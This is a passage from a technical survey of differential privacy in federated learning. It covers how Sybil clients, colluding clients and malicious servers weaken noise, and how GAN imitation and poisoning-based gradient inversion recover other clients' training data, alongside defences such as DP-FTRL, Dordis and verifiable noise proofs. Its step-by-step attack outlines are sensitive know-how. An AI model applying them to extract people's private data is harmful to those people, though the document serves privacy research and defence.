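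Hostile clients can weaken the privacy benefit of random sampling. In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) explain that if each step uses k records picked uniformly at random from n, the noise can be reduced to k/n of its usual level for the same ε. With 1,000 users out of a million, a thousandth of the noise is enough.

This calculation assumes that nobody knows who took part. In the earlier example with a million users, 1,000 per round and z = 1, the total privacy loss after a thousand rounds was only 1.28. On average, a phone takes part in one of those thousand rounds. An attacker who knows which one can ignore the other 999, and in that round only the noise protects the phone. A single release with z = 1 has ρ = 0.5. The usual conversion,

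ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

gives an ε of about 5.3 at δ = 0.00001. If the phone took part in four rounds and the attacker knows all four, ρ is 2 and ε is about 11.6. The server has added exactly the noise it promised, but the stated ε doesn't apply to this attacker.

An attacker may know which rounds the victim joins because it knows the victim's habits, or because the same ten hospitals take part every time. It may also infer the rounds from the models, as later attacks on language models do. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, found that when clients hold large datasets, the output can reveal with high confidence which clients the server sampled. A selected client adds many records to the training at once, so its presence is easier to detect than a single record's. Random participation still gave better privacy guarantees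 than only sampling records within each client.

Sampling within a client is easier to keep secret because the client chooses the records on its own device, where other clients can neither see nor influence the choice. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) relies on a theorem for a client that trains on a random fraction q of its own records. If the method has a privacy budget of ε ≤ 1 without sampling, sampling lowers it to 2qε, so using a tenth of the records reduces ε = 1 to 0.2. This sampling hides individual records but not what they have in common.

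Even an honest server may be unable to sample uniformly, because it can choose only among the phones that are available. In *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins*, Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi (2022) let each client decide at random whether to take part, so the server doesn't have to do the sampling. However, clients must trust a shuffler, an intermediary that mixes their messages so that nobody can tell who sent which.

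### Training without the sampling credit

Kairouz and colleagues avoid the problem with DP-FTRL, a method whose guarantee does not depend on which clients take part in which round. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order in which the data arrive. The server adds noise to sums of updates over blocks of rounds, rather than adding fresh noise to each round's update, and builds the model from those noisy sums.

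The blocks form a binary tree. To obtain the total after seven rounds, the server adds the noised sums for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so the total contains three draws of noise instead of seven. But each update enters several blocks, so each block needs more noise. Over 1,024 rounds, an update enters 11 blocks, and a running total uses at most ten. For a client that takes part once, each block needs 11 times the variance that a single round would need. The total therefore has at most 110 units of variance, compared with 1,024 if every round had its own independent noise. For the same guarantee, the standard deviation of the noise is about a third as large.

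In their experiments, DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD with the sampling credit at moderate to large ε. It was less accurate at small ε, but could match DP-SGD with somewhat more computation. They also corrected their first privacy analysis, in which they had overlooked that a user who takes part repeatedly can enter the same block more than once.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) shows that when noise is linked across rounds, a malicious server could repeat a round with different groups of clients, use Sybil clients to fill the groups, and work out the earlier noise from the results. The paper proposes adding the noise inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the server's owner cannot read or alter. Randomly chosen clients check that the server has not rewound the training, and a forged history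 passes with a probability of about one in 100 million. The paper proves differential privacy against a malicious server that controls some of the clients, with a small, constant overhead for each client. However, clients must trust the hardware, and attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware through side channels such as timing.

### Noise in shares

In the distributed arrangement, hostile clients can remove noise. Suppose the sum needs noise with variance σ², of which each of n clients adds σ²/n. If m clients are hostile, they can leave out their shares. They can also add them as instructed, remember the values and subtract them from the published sum. In both cases, the noise that still hides the victim has variance

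((n − m) / n) · σ²

Clients that follow the protocol but pool what they know can remove as much noise as clients that cheat. They cannot remove more, because they don't know what noise the clients outside their group added.

The loss of privacy depends on ρ, which is inversely proportional to the variance. For n = 100 and δ = 0.00001, the conversion formula gives:

| Hostile clients | Noise variance left | Actual ε if the plan was 2 | Actual ε if the plan was 8 |
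|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 99% | 2.01 | 8.05 |
| 50 | 50% | 2.9 | 11.9 |
| 90 | 10% | 6.9 | 32 |
| 99 | 1% | 27 | 174 |

One hostile client among a hundred barely weakens the privacy guarantee. If half the clients are hostile, they weaken it seriously, and if all but the victim are hostile, it is practically worthless. Among ten hospitals, a single hostile one does more damage because each is supposed to add a tenth of the noise.

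If the designers can put an upper limit on m, they can correct for this by having each client add variance σ²/(n − m), so that the honest clients' shares alone add up to at least σ². With n = 100 and m = 1, this increases the standard deviation of the noise in the sum by half a percent when every client is honest. With m = 50, the variance doubles and the standard deviation rises by 41%.

Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed HDMM*, prove that this correction works for statistical queries such as census tables, even if the server colludes with the hostile clients. In tests with 1,000 clients, they allowed for up to 30% hostile clients, which makes the noise about 20% larger. Errors grew slowly with this allowance and stayed within a small factor of a trusted server's. When they allowed for 5%, local noise gave errors about ten times as large. *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for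 clients to vote privately on training settings, proposes the same correction. It also notes that one client's share becomes negligible as the number of clients grows.

Sybil clients can also add too much noise. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that this slows training or stops the model from converging, even when the server uses two common rules for resisting abnormal updates. The extra noise harms the model but doesn't weaken anyone's privacy guarantee.

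### A victim surrounded by Sybil clients

The last row of the table describes the attack in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023). A malicious server selects one victim and fills the other places in the round with Sybil clients, which upload zeros and add no noise. Secure aggregation works correctly, but the sum it gives the server is just the victim's update with the victim's own small share of noise.

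In this version of the noise scheme, each of M clients adds noise with variance σ²C²/(M − 1), so the total still reaches the planned σ²C² if one client adds none. With M = 100, the noise in the victim's upload has about a hundredth of the planned variance, and so about a tenth of the planned standard deviation.

Before sending the model to the victim, the server also sets the weights of the first layer so that each neuron responds to very few of the victim's images. If a neuron responds to only one, the gradient of its weights is a scaled copy of that image. The same image can appear in the gradients of up to 70 of the layer's 1,000 neurons, each time with different noise. The server groups similar copies and averages them, which removes much of the noise. The attack recovered recognisable photographs from CIFAR-10 and sentences from film reviews.

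The researchers then replaced some of the Sybils with honest clients, in rounds with 50 participants and 20 images each. When all the other participants were Sybils, the server could separate 87% of the victim's images from one another according to the paper's table, or 95% according to its text. This fell to 40% with nine other honest clients and to zero with 39. These percentages count images that weren't mixed with others, but many of those images were still very noisy. Other honest clients help protect the victim because they add noise and their gradients overlap with the victim's.

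This attacker is much stronger than a lone malicious client. It chooses which clients take part, sets the model's weights directly and can send the victim a specially prepared model. A client can do none of this. It may be able to register Sybils, and the researchers cite a project in which Google employees added 189 Sybil devices to the training of the company's phone keyboard. But an honest server still has to select the Sybils. If 10% of registered clients are Sybils and the server picks 100 clients at random, about ten will be Sybils and about 90% of the noise variance will remain. The chance of selecting 50 or more Sybils is below one in 10^20.

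### Noise that survives dropouts and collusion

When a phone loses its connection, the noise it would have added is lost too. Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, simulated this with the recorded behaviour of real mobile users. They planned for a total of ε = 6 over 150 rounds on CIFAR-10, but the missing noise raised it to 8.6. If clients add enough extra noise to cover the worst case, the model is less accurate whenever fewer of them drop out.

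Their system, later renamed Dordis, lets clients add too much noise at first and then removes the surplus. Suppose four clients take part, up to two may drop out, and the sum needs a variance of 1. Each client adds a variance of 1/2, made up of three separate pieces of 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6. What happens next depends on how many clients remain:

- If all four remain, the server removes the pieces of 1/12 and 1/6 from each, which leaves 4 × 1/4 = 1.
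- If three remain, it removes only the pieces of 1/6, which leaves 3 × (1/4 + 1/12) = 1.
- If two remain, it removes nothing, and the total is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

A computer can generate each piece of noise from a short random seed, so the clients send the server only the seeds of the surplus pieces, at about 20 bytes per seed, instead of noise vectors as long as the model. They also give one another encrypted shares of their seeds in case a client disconnects during the removal.

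A malicious server could understate how many clients dropped out in order to remove more noise. If the system tolerates a 60% dropout rate, this could leave only 40% of the required variance. To prevent this, every remaining client signs the round number, and the others check the signatures before they reveal any seeds. Clients also add slightly more noise to allow for collusion, and about 1.5% more variance is enough if 1% of the selected clients collude.

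Jiang and colleagues prove that a malicious server working with a limited number of clients cannot obtain a sum with less than the required noise unless it can break the cryptography. This protects honest clients from the server and other clients, and barely reduces accuracy. The main drawback is time, since secure aggregation took 86% to 91% of the training time in their tests, though processing the update in overlapping chunks made training up to 2.4 times as fast.

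The proof does not cover a round full of Sybils (fake clients), because it assumes a limit on how many of the selected clients collude. The researchers consider large-scale collusion unlikely, since 1% of Apple's devices would be about 20 million. But that argument is about existing devices, which an attacker would have to take over. The researchers rely on verified identities and on a way for clients to check that the selection was random to keep a server from inventing clients or choosing its accomplices.

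### Proofs that the noise is honest

Anyone who adds the wrong noise can blame the result on chance. In *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, Biswas and Cormode (2023) give the example of a server that could shift a poll on pizza toppings in favor of pineapple and attribute the difference to noise. They therefore require the server to prove that it drew the noise correctly, using a zero-knowledge proof that does not reveal the noise's value. Their method covers counts, such as votes per topping. It relies on limits to what the parties can compute, and they prove that every method needs such limits on both sides.

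Biswas and Cormode also designed a version for several servers that may collude, and *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) gives a faster method for the same setting. Checking each server's noise separately isn't enough, because two servers could use r and −r, which each look like a proper random draw but cancel out. In VDDP, each server first commits to a secret seed, which fixes the seed without revealing it. An outside verifier then publishes a second seed, and the server must compute its noise from both. Since the servers don't know the verifier's seeds in advance, they can't coordinate their noise. The verifier can't work out the noise without the servers' secret seeds.

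Clients split their data among the servers so that no single server can read it. Their privacy is safe as long as at least one of the servers handling their data is honest and the verifier follows the protocol, even if the verifier shares everything it sees. Each server adds a full copy of the noise, so with three servers the total noise has three times the variance of a single copy. Producing the proofs was 50 to 4,000,000 times faster than with Biswas and Cormode's method, with the largest gains at small ε. The protocol handles counts and similar linear queries, but not yet neural network training.

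These proofs protect the analyst from false results and the clients from servers that weaken the noise. The servers add all the noise in this design, so hostile clients have none to withhold. Proofs would help less if each client had to add its own share of the noise and prove that it had done so. As Boenisch and colleagues explain, Sybils could compute correct gradients, add correct noise and prove both, but the server that controls them could still subtract everything they sent, because it would know the noise they had added.

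### Full noise on every upload

Under local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its upload on its own. Other clients can leave out their noise or reveal it to the attacker, but the victim's noise remains. If 99 of 100 clients collude and subtract their contributions from the sum, they are left with the victim's noised upload, which is still protected at the planned ε of, say, 8. In the distributed arrangement, the same collusion raised ε from the planned 8 to 174.

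The average that clients receive is nevertheless much less noisy than a single upload. If each upload has independent noise with variance σ², the average of n uploads has noise with variance σ²/n. With 100 clients, the standard deviation of the noise is a tenth as large. Averaging might therefore seem to remove the protection that each client's noise was meant to provide.

The guarantee still holds, because it covers anything computed from the noised upload without using the victim's data again. The server averages that upload with the other clients' uploads. Within a round, the other uploads do not depend on the victim's current data, so averaging cannot raise the victim's ε. Over many rounds, the privacy losses from the victim's uploads add up as before.

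Suppose C = 1, z = 1 and n = 100. In a single upload, the client's contribution has length at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in any one direction. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.1 and the contribution to at most 0.01, so the contribution is a tenth as large relative to the noise as it was in the upload, and harder to detect. If every upload has ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001, the ε against an attacker who sees only the average is about 0.7 when the other clients add their noise honestly, and about 1.0 when 50 clients are hostile.

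A pattern shared by many clients is still detectable, as it is under central noise. Even if only 20 of the 100 updates point in the same direction, their combined contribution to the average can reach 0.2, or twice the noise.

Some designs deliberately make noise cancel in the average. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) analyses a scheme in which pairs of clients share random noise, which one adds and the other subtracts, and each client also adds independent noise. The shared noise helps hide each upload from a curious server, even if some clients collude with it. But in a plain average the shared noise of honest pairs cancels, so only the independent noise protects those clients from another client.

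Local noise reduces accuracy the most and can also slow training, but it lets each client control its own protection. Even so, an attacker who wants to know what one class of images looks like across many clients can learn far more from the average of their uploads than from any single upload, without exceeding any client's privacy budget.

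## Imitating a victim's class of data with a generative network

The claim that differential privacy fails against a hostile client goes back to an attack that recovers what a class of data looks like. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) showed that one participant in joint training could produce pictures resembling another participant's handwritten digits or face, even when the participants added noise to what they shared. They call this use of noise "utterly futile" in their abstract, but they also write that their attack is not on differential privacy itself, and that protecting whole users instead of single records would stop it.

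### How the attack works

The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones, and the generator adjusts its weights until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The generator never receives real images and learns about them only through the discriminator's output.

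Training a discriminator normally requires real images. The attacker has none of the target class a, but the victim trains the shared model on images of that class, and the attacker receives that model. Let p_a(x) be the probability that the shared model assigns to class a for an image x. The attacker copies the model, feeds it images G(z) generated from random numbers z, and adjusts the generator to raise the average of p_a(G(z)).

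A high p_a alone doesn't guarantee a good picture, because neural networks confidently classify many unrecognizable images. An older technique, model inversion, searches for inputs that a finished classifier assigns to the chosen class. Hitaj and colleagues got no clear digits when they tried model inversion on a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, but they did get clear digits from a generator trained alongside the classifier.

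The attacker can also make the victim's updates more informative. Suppose the victim has images of 3s and 1s, while the attacker has only 1s and wants to know what the victim's 3s look like. The participants agree on a list of labels before training, and the attacker adds a label c for data it doesn't have. It then repeats these steps:

1. Download the current model and train the generator to imitate 3s.
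2. Label the generated 3s as class c and add them to its own training data.
3. Train on this data and upload the result like any other participant.
4. Wait for the victim, whose copy of the model now confuses real 3s with class c, to correct the mistake.

*Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019) attributes the attack's power to the victim's correction. Under the usual training loss for classifiers, the gradient for an image of class a with respect to the model's raw scores is p_a − 1 for class a and p_k for any other class k. If the model already recognises a real 3 with probability p_a = 0.99, none of these values exceeds 0.01 in size, so the image hardly affects the victim's update. If the fake images have lowered p_a to 0.4 and raised p_c to 0.6, the values for a and c are −0.6 and 0.6. The signal is then 60 times as strong, and it strengthens the features that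 separate real 3s from generated ones, which are the details the generator still gets wrong.

### Digits and faces

Hitaj and colleagues attacked a 2015 collaborative learning system, using its designers' code. Each participant in the system downloaded the shared weights, trained on its own data and uploaded some or all of the changes before the next one began.

In the MNIST tests, the victim had the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker had 5 to 9 plus the extra, fake class. The generator produced recognisable digits from the victim's half, even when the participants exchanged only 10% of the weights. Results became good once the shared model was about 80% accurate. The images were much clearer with the fake class than without it, when the attacker only observed, even after only 50 epochs (passes through the data) per participant.

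The face experiments used 400 small greyscale photographs of 40 people, ten of each. In the largest test, 40 honest participants each had one person's photographs, and the attacker had no data at all. The attacker trained only on its own generated images and still reconstructed the victim's face. The attack reportedly also worked with differential privacy switched on.

They tested several privacy budgets with two participants. The system set a budget for each uploaded weight, so the total for one epoch depends on the number of weights. The digit network had 105,707. If a participant uploads all of them and the budgets simply add up, the totals are:

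| Budget per weight | Total ε per epoch | Did the shared model learn? | Generated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.6 million | Yes, but more slowly | Recognisable |
| 10 | 1.06 million | Yes, but more slowly | Recognisable |
| 0.01 | 1,057 | No | Unclear |

The two budgets at which the attack worked guarantee practically no privacy. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, illustrated this in a reply that maidousj (2019) quotes in *Deep learning and differential privacy notes*. Suppose a procedure draws two random 64-bit numbers and releases their value if they are equal, but otherwise releases a secret 64-bit number. It satisfies differential privacy with ε = 88.7, yet it reveals the secret except with a probability of one in 2^64.

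Simply adding the per-weight budgets overstates the total for the smallest budget. With better accounting, 0.01 per weight gives a total of about 21 for one epoch and 375 for 50 epochs, at δ = 0.00001. Even the setting that stopped the attack therefore had a weak formal guarantee, and the attack may have failed only because the model had learned nothing that the generative network could imitate.

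Hitaj and colleagues acknowledged that the privacy budgets were very large, but argued that the attack would work under any record-level method that still let the model learn. This is plausible, because Abadi and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, both well above the 80% at which the generator began to work. But Abadi and colleagues trained on all the digits in one place, and Hitaj and colleagues did not test the attack against that method. Success at ε = 2 would not contradict the record-level guarantee, because removing one 3 from thousands hardly changes what the model learns about 3s.

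### When a class belongs to one person

Alice's phone holds ten photographs of her, and no other client has any. Record-level privacy hides whether any one photograph was in the training data, but a model can learn her face from the other nine and reveal it without violating the guarantee for any photograph. A password that appears in many messages can leak in the same way.

User-level privacy limits how much all the data on Alice's phone can change the model. If her phone took no part in training, the generator could produce her face only by chance. Hitaj and colleagues agreed that privacy at the level of a user or device would protect against their attack, but they did not know how to build a practical system with it. McMahan and colleagues trained language models with user-level privacy the same year.

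However, the enormous privacy budget is enough to explain why the attack succeeded, so the experiments don't show that the choice of unit caused the failure. Hitaj and colleagues called the protection record-level, but McSherry pointed out that the 2015 system's designers had defined its budget for each participant. The system clipped every uploaded gradient to a fixed range and scaled the noise to the full width of that range, so the noise covered any change in a participant's data, even a complete replacement. The case for protecting users instead of records rests on the definition of differential privacy, not on these tests.

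User-level privacy requires a model to behave almost as it would have without any one person's data, so it necessarily limits how well the model can learn a class that only one person supplies. Suppose Alice's phone holds the only training photographs of her, and a face recogniser trained without it would correctly name her in a new photograph one time in 40. At a user-level ε of 2, a model trained with her phone can name her at most about 18% of the time, since e²/40 is about 0.18.

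Hitaj and colleagues concluded that a model can either learn successfully or keep its data private. McSherry thought that a sensible learning method should not reveal details of a class that only one person supplies, and that the attack had exposed a system that overfitted to individuals. Learning and privacy do not conflict in this way if 1,000 clients supply images of 3s. Removing any one client leaves 999, so a model with user-level privacy can still learn what a 3 looks like, and an attacker can use it to generate an image of one.

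### Whether a population pattern can be private

Researchers disagree about whether drawing that 3 is a privacy breach. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, defended the use of differential privacy in the US census. Critics had found that the noised data still allowed accurate predictions of people's ethnicity from their names and addresses. Bun and colleagues argued that counting such inferences as privacy violations would define science as a privacy attack. They gave the example of medical studies showing that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows that a man smokes can then infer that his risk is higher, even if the studies ended before he was born.

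A common older test of privacy compares what an attacker believes about a person before and after a data release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that this test counts everything the attacker learns as a violation, including general facts, such as those about smoking. Differential privacy instead compares what the attacker learns with and without the person's data.

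Vitaly Shmatikov, who had co-designed the system under attack, applied similar reasoning to the generated digits and faces. In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Privacy in the Year 2027*, he defined a breach as the gap between what a model reveals about a member of its training set and what it reveals about anyone else in the population. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, describes a GAN attack on a model that classified faces by gender. The GAN produced a generic female face, which did not reveal whether a particular woman's photograph had been in the training data.

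Melis and colleagues argued that the images generated in the original attack looked like training data only because all images of the digit 9, or of one person, look alike. They found no evidence that the attack reconstructs actual training images, or even distinguishes them from other images of the same class. They also knew of no real deployment in which one participant held all the data for a class.

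Hitaj and colleagues left open whether their attack violates privacy, and thought it depended on the data. If a device holds only the records of cancer patients, the attacker sees records of invented patients who all have cancer. If it holds pictures of Alice, the attacker may learn that she wears glasses, even if the generated face isn't exactly hers. Han and Wang go further in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, arguing that inferences from other people's records can disclose private information about an individual. For example, if 95% of the people in a small group have a disease, anyone who knows that Bob belongs to the group can be fairly sure that he has it. That may harm Bob, but it isn't a loss of privacy under differential privacy, because he could not have prevented it by withholding his record.

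Whether the attack leaked anything about Alice depends on what we compare. The generated face may resemble her training photographs no more than it resembles other photographs of her, in which case nothing leaked by the test of Melis and colleagues. But the attacker can generate the faces only of people who took part in training, so a comparison between people shows that Alice's participation exposed her. User-level privacy limits this kind of exposure.

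A client isn't always one person, though. If one hospital treats all the patients with a rare disease, a generated scan may show what the disease looks like across hundreds of patients but reveal little about any one of them. The hospital would need privacy for the whole client to hide that it treats the disease, but not to protect its patients.

Melis and colleagues also demonstrated leaks unrelated to the model's purpose. In one test with 12 participants, the model learned to detect smiles, and the attacker tried to tell which combined updates included a batch of photographs of people in sunglasses. The attacker's score ranked an update with such a batch above one without about 80% of the time. Record-level privacy doesn't prevent this, because many records share the property. Participant-level privacy limits it in theory, but a gender classifier they trained with the noise this requires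 failed to converge with up to 30 participants.

### Later attacks with generative networks

Federated averaging makes the original attack harder. In the 2015 system, participants took turns, so the server added the attacker's changes to the shared model without averaging. With two participants, any change since the attacker's last turn came from the victim. When a server averages 100 equal clients, the attacker's update has a weight of 1%, and the victim's contribution is mixed with those of 98 others. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (2018) judges that averaging would make the malicious client's influence trivial. It instead considers a malicious server, which can inspect each client's update and try to recover what distinguishes one client from the rest. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) adds that training a GAN takes too much computation for attacks from ordinary consumer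 devices.

Researchers have nevertheless continued to study attacks by clients. *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (2023) studies a malicious client that imitates the distribution of other clients' data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes how such an attack reconstructed medical images, and suggests that noise makes it harder for the generator to learn a sensitive distribution. *The Federation Strikes Back* draws the same distinction as Hitaj and colleagues, and describes the original attack as resilient to record-level privacy, at least when the privacy budget lets the model keep learning.

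Tests of this attack have changed less than the models people now train. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), each client again holds only some of the classes, which makes it easier to attribute a class to a victim. The September 2026 survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* still lists MNIST and synthetic data as the test data for GAN-based inference. Success on small images of digits is weak evidence that a client could reconstruct varied, high-resolution photographs from an average over many people.

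Better generators could narrow this gap. *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (2024) uses leaked gradients to steer a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. A client would not normally see these gradients but could also use a diffusion model. The diffusion model's ability to remove noise does not weaken the privacy guarantee, which covers any computation on the released model. However, a generator already trained on millions of faces has much less left to learn about a victim's face. It can also produce a sharp, convincing face that belongs to nobody in the training data, so image quality is poor evidence of a leak.

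Few experiments have directly tested client-side generators against user-level noise. In principle, the noise limits what any generator can learn about one client, even if the attacker uses a fake class, but not what it can learn about features that many clients share.

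## Inverting the global update to recover a chosen class of samples

Gradient inversion is an attempt to recover the actual images that clients trained on, whereas a generative network only imitates a class of images. Researchers long treated it as an attack by the server, since a client sees only the average of everyone's gradients. Two papers from 2023 and 2024 showed that a client can do it too, at least in small groups.

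### A client that only observes

*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies a curious client that takes part in two consecutive rounds and inverts the global update. The client uses as many dummy images as the clients trained on in the round that produced the update.

The attacker doesn't know which images belong to which client, so it pretends that one large client holds them all. If every client takes a single training step, this is exact, because the average of the clients' gradients is the gradient of the combined batch. With more steps the clients' models drift apart, and the attacker's simulation no longer matches what happened. For τ steps, K clients, N images in total and a learning rate of η, Wilson and colleagues derived an expected error of roughly

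(τ(τ − 1) / 2) · η² · ((K − 1) / N) · Cov(J, g)

Here g is the gradient for one image, J describes how that gradient changes with the weights, and Cov is their covariance. Compared with two steps, three steps give 3 times the error and eight steps give 28 times. The error disappears if the attacker simulates each client separately, but the attacker would then have to know which labels belong to the same client.

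The experiments used MNIST digits and labelled photographs from ImageNet. Each client took three training steps on the same 16 images, and the attacker attempted the reconstruction after the first round. The original images were 128 × 128 pixels, but the attacker searched for 32 × 32 versions to reduce the number of unknowns.

Two diffusion models then cleaned up the blurry reconstructions. One removed noise and increased the resolution, which improved the reconstructions by 20–30% on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look (lower is better). The other started from a random picture of the right class and adjusted it until it resembled the blurry reconstruction. Its output looks like a photograph, but much of the fine detail comes from the diffusion model rather than the blurry reconstruction, and the researchers advise against judging it pixel by pixel.

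The reconstructed photographs were recognisable with two, four or eight clients. Eight clients with 16 images each put 128 images into one update. Quality fell steadily as the number of clients or the number of images per client grew, and with 16 clients only some of the images were reconstructed well. Dividing the images unevenly among the clients made almost no difference.

The attacker needs to know the learning rate and the total number of images. It can guess both and check the guess, because a good one also reconstructs the attacker's own images, which are part of the update. The timing is a harder condition to meet, since the attack works best on simple, barely trained networks, whose gradients are large. The researchers did not test the attack against noise. A curious client also cannot choose what it recovers, because it gets whatever the other clients trained on in that round.

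In asynchronous federated learning, the server updates the global model without waiting for a full round of clients, so an update may average over fewer clients than the system's size suggests. *LATTEO* (2025) explains that the difference between two global models may then contain a single client's gradient, which an attacker can invert directly.

Inversion has also improved a great deal. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from one round, exactly and with their labels. The attacker only had to observe an honestly trained network. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled all the weights. The new method uses ideas from error-correcting codes that rebuild lost data.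 If every client takes a single step, the global update is the gradient of one combined batch, so a client in a small group, such as ten hospitals that use 12 scans each, should in principle also be able to use the method. Without noise, averaging over a group of that size may give very little protection.

### Making one class stand out

In *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed CGI, an attack in which a malicious client targets a class of its choice by making the global model fail badly on it. Honest clients with images of that class then compute large gradients to correct the mistake, much as the victim in the GAN attack corrected the fake class.

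The attack works if the gradient of the target image, g_target, dominates those of all the images from other classes:

‖g_target‖ ≫ Σ_j ‖g_j‖

Suppose the target's gradient has length 100 and every other image's has length 0.1. In a batch of 32, the other 31 gradients add up to a length of at most 3.1, so the batch gradient is almost a scaled copy of the target's. In a round with 50 batches of this size, the other 1,599 gradients could add up to a length of about 160 if they all pointed the same way, but only about 4 if their directions were unrelated.

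The other gradients are small only when the model already classifies those images well. The attacker therefore waits until training has nearly finished, whereas the curious client does best at the very start. The attack then has three steps:

1. Build a malicious model that fails on the target class and works normally on the rest.
2. Over several rounds, send updates that pull the global model towards the malicious one.
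3. Invert every later global update by searching for an image with the target label whose gradient points in the same direction as the update.

How the attacker builds the malicious model depends on the data it has. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- With full knowledge, it has typical images of every class. It trains a model on all the other classes and also trains it never to give any of those images the target label.
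- With semi-knowledge, it has images of the target class and of some others. It takes the nearly finished global model, raises the model's error on the target class, and uses its other images to repair the damage to the remaining classes.
- With no knowledge, it has no images of the target class. It first uses model inversion on the global model to get vague, distorted pictures of the class, and then proceeds as with semi-knowledge.

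On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the malicious model's loss on the target class was 262 with full knowledge, 31 with semi-knowledge and 35 with none. Its loss on the other classes was below 0.16. A model that gave all 100 classes equal probability would have a loss of 4.6, so the malicious model was confidently wrong about the target class in all three cases.

About 20% of the clients were malicious. They blended their harmful updates with honest ones, which got them past all four robust aggregation rules in the tests, although rules that check updates against trusted data made the poisoning harder.

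### How good the recovered images were

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients*, published a longer version under the name PGLC. They used ResNet18, a common image network, and three datasets. With ten clients and no defence, the LPIPS scores were:

| Dataset | Image size | Images per batch | Older attacks | Full knowledge | Semi-knowledge | No knowledge |
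|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 32 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 32 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| CalTech256 | 112 × 112 | 8 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The older attacks, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, produced only noise. PGLC produced recognisable objects, though far from exact copies. A typical pixel was off by 13% to 31% of the full brightness range.

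The evidence comes from few images. In a second set of tests, for example, the average LPIPS of 0.377 without a defence was taken over nine values, one for each combination of dataset and knowledge level. Scores also varied a lot between settings, especially for attackers without full knowledge. Reconstruction quality fell as batches grew to about 250 images or the number of clients rose from 10 to 50, although Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker could compensate by further raising the loss on the target class.

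I think the main weakness is elsewhere.

In the main tests, each global update contained exactly one image of the target class. That is unlikely in a large group if the class is common. Forty honest clients with 32 images each use 1,280 images per round. If all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 were equally common, about 13 of those would belong to the target class, and only about one round in 30,000 would contain exactly one. With eight honest clients, it would be about one round in five. When Wei and colleagues put two or four target images into one update, the attack still recovered them, but it mixed features of similar images. The attack therefore suits small groups and rare classes, and a rare class, such as an unusual disease, may be the most sensitive.

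The attacker also has to wait, because it can't tell in advance when a target image will appear. The poisoning needed at least 7.5% of the clients to be malicious. One hospital out of ten is enough, but among a million phones the attacker would need 75,000. The poisoning can also show up in the global model's test accuracy. On CIFAR-100 without a defence, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.0% with semi-knowledge and to 64.9% with no knowledge, but rose slightly with full knowledge.

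In 2025 Yue and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the curious-client attack, followed it with their attack by a malicious client.

### The test with differential privacy

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that differential privacy could fail, though they did not test the defense. They reasoned that poisoning magnifies the target's gradient, so the noise would have to grow with it, which would ruin the model.

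The 2025 version includes a test with differential privacy, using a clipping bound of C = 1 and δ = 0.00001. PSNR measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and SSIM measures structural similarity, with 1 for identical images. Higher scores on both mean a closer reconstruction.

| ε | Model's test accuracy | PSNR | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 48.8% | 15.7 | 0.198 | 0.456 |
| 10 | 25.0% | 9.0 | 0.307 | 0.317 |
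| 5 | 19.3% | 6.8 | 0.357 | 0.239 |
| 1 | 0.45% | 4.4 | 0.540 | 0.138 |

The researchers concluded that differential privacy is ineffective against their attack, because the reconstructed picture still had meaningful features at ε = 1, where the model had become useless. The measurements support this only weakly. A plain mid-grey rectangle is never wrong by more than half the brightness range, so its PSNR, which measures pixel-by-pixel accuracy, is always at least 6 dB. The reconstruction's PSNR was below 6 dB at ε = 1 and barely above it at ε = 5. However, LPIPS and SSIM suggest that some shapes survived.

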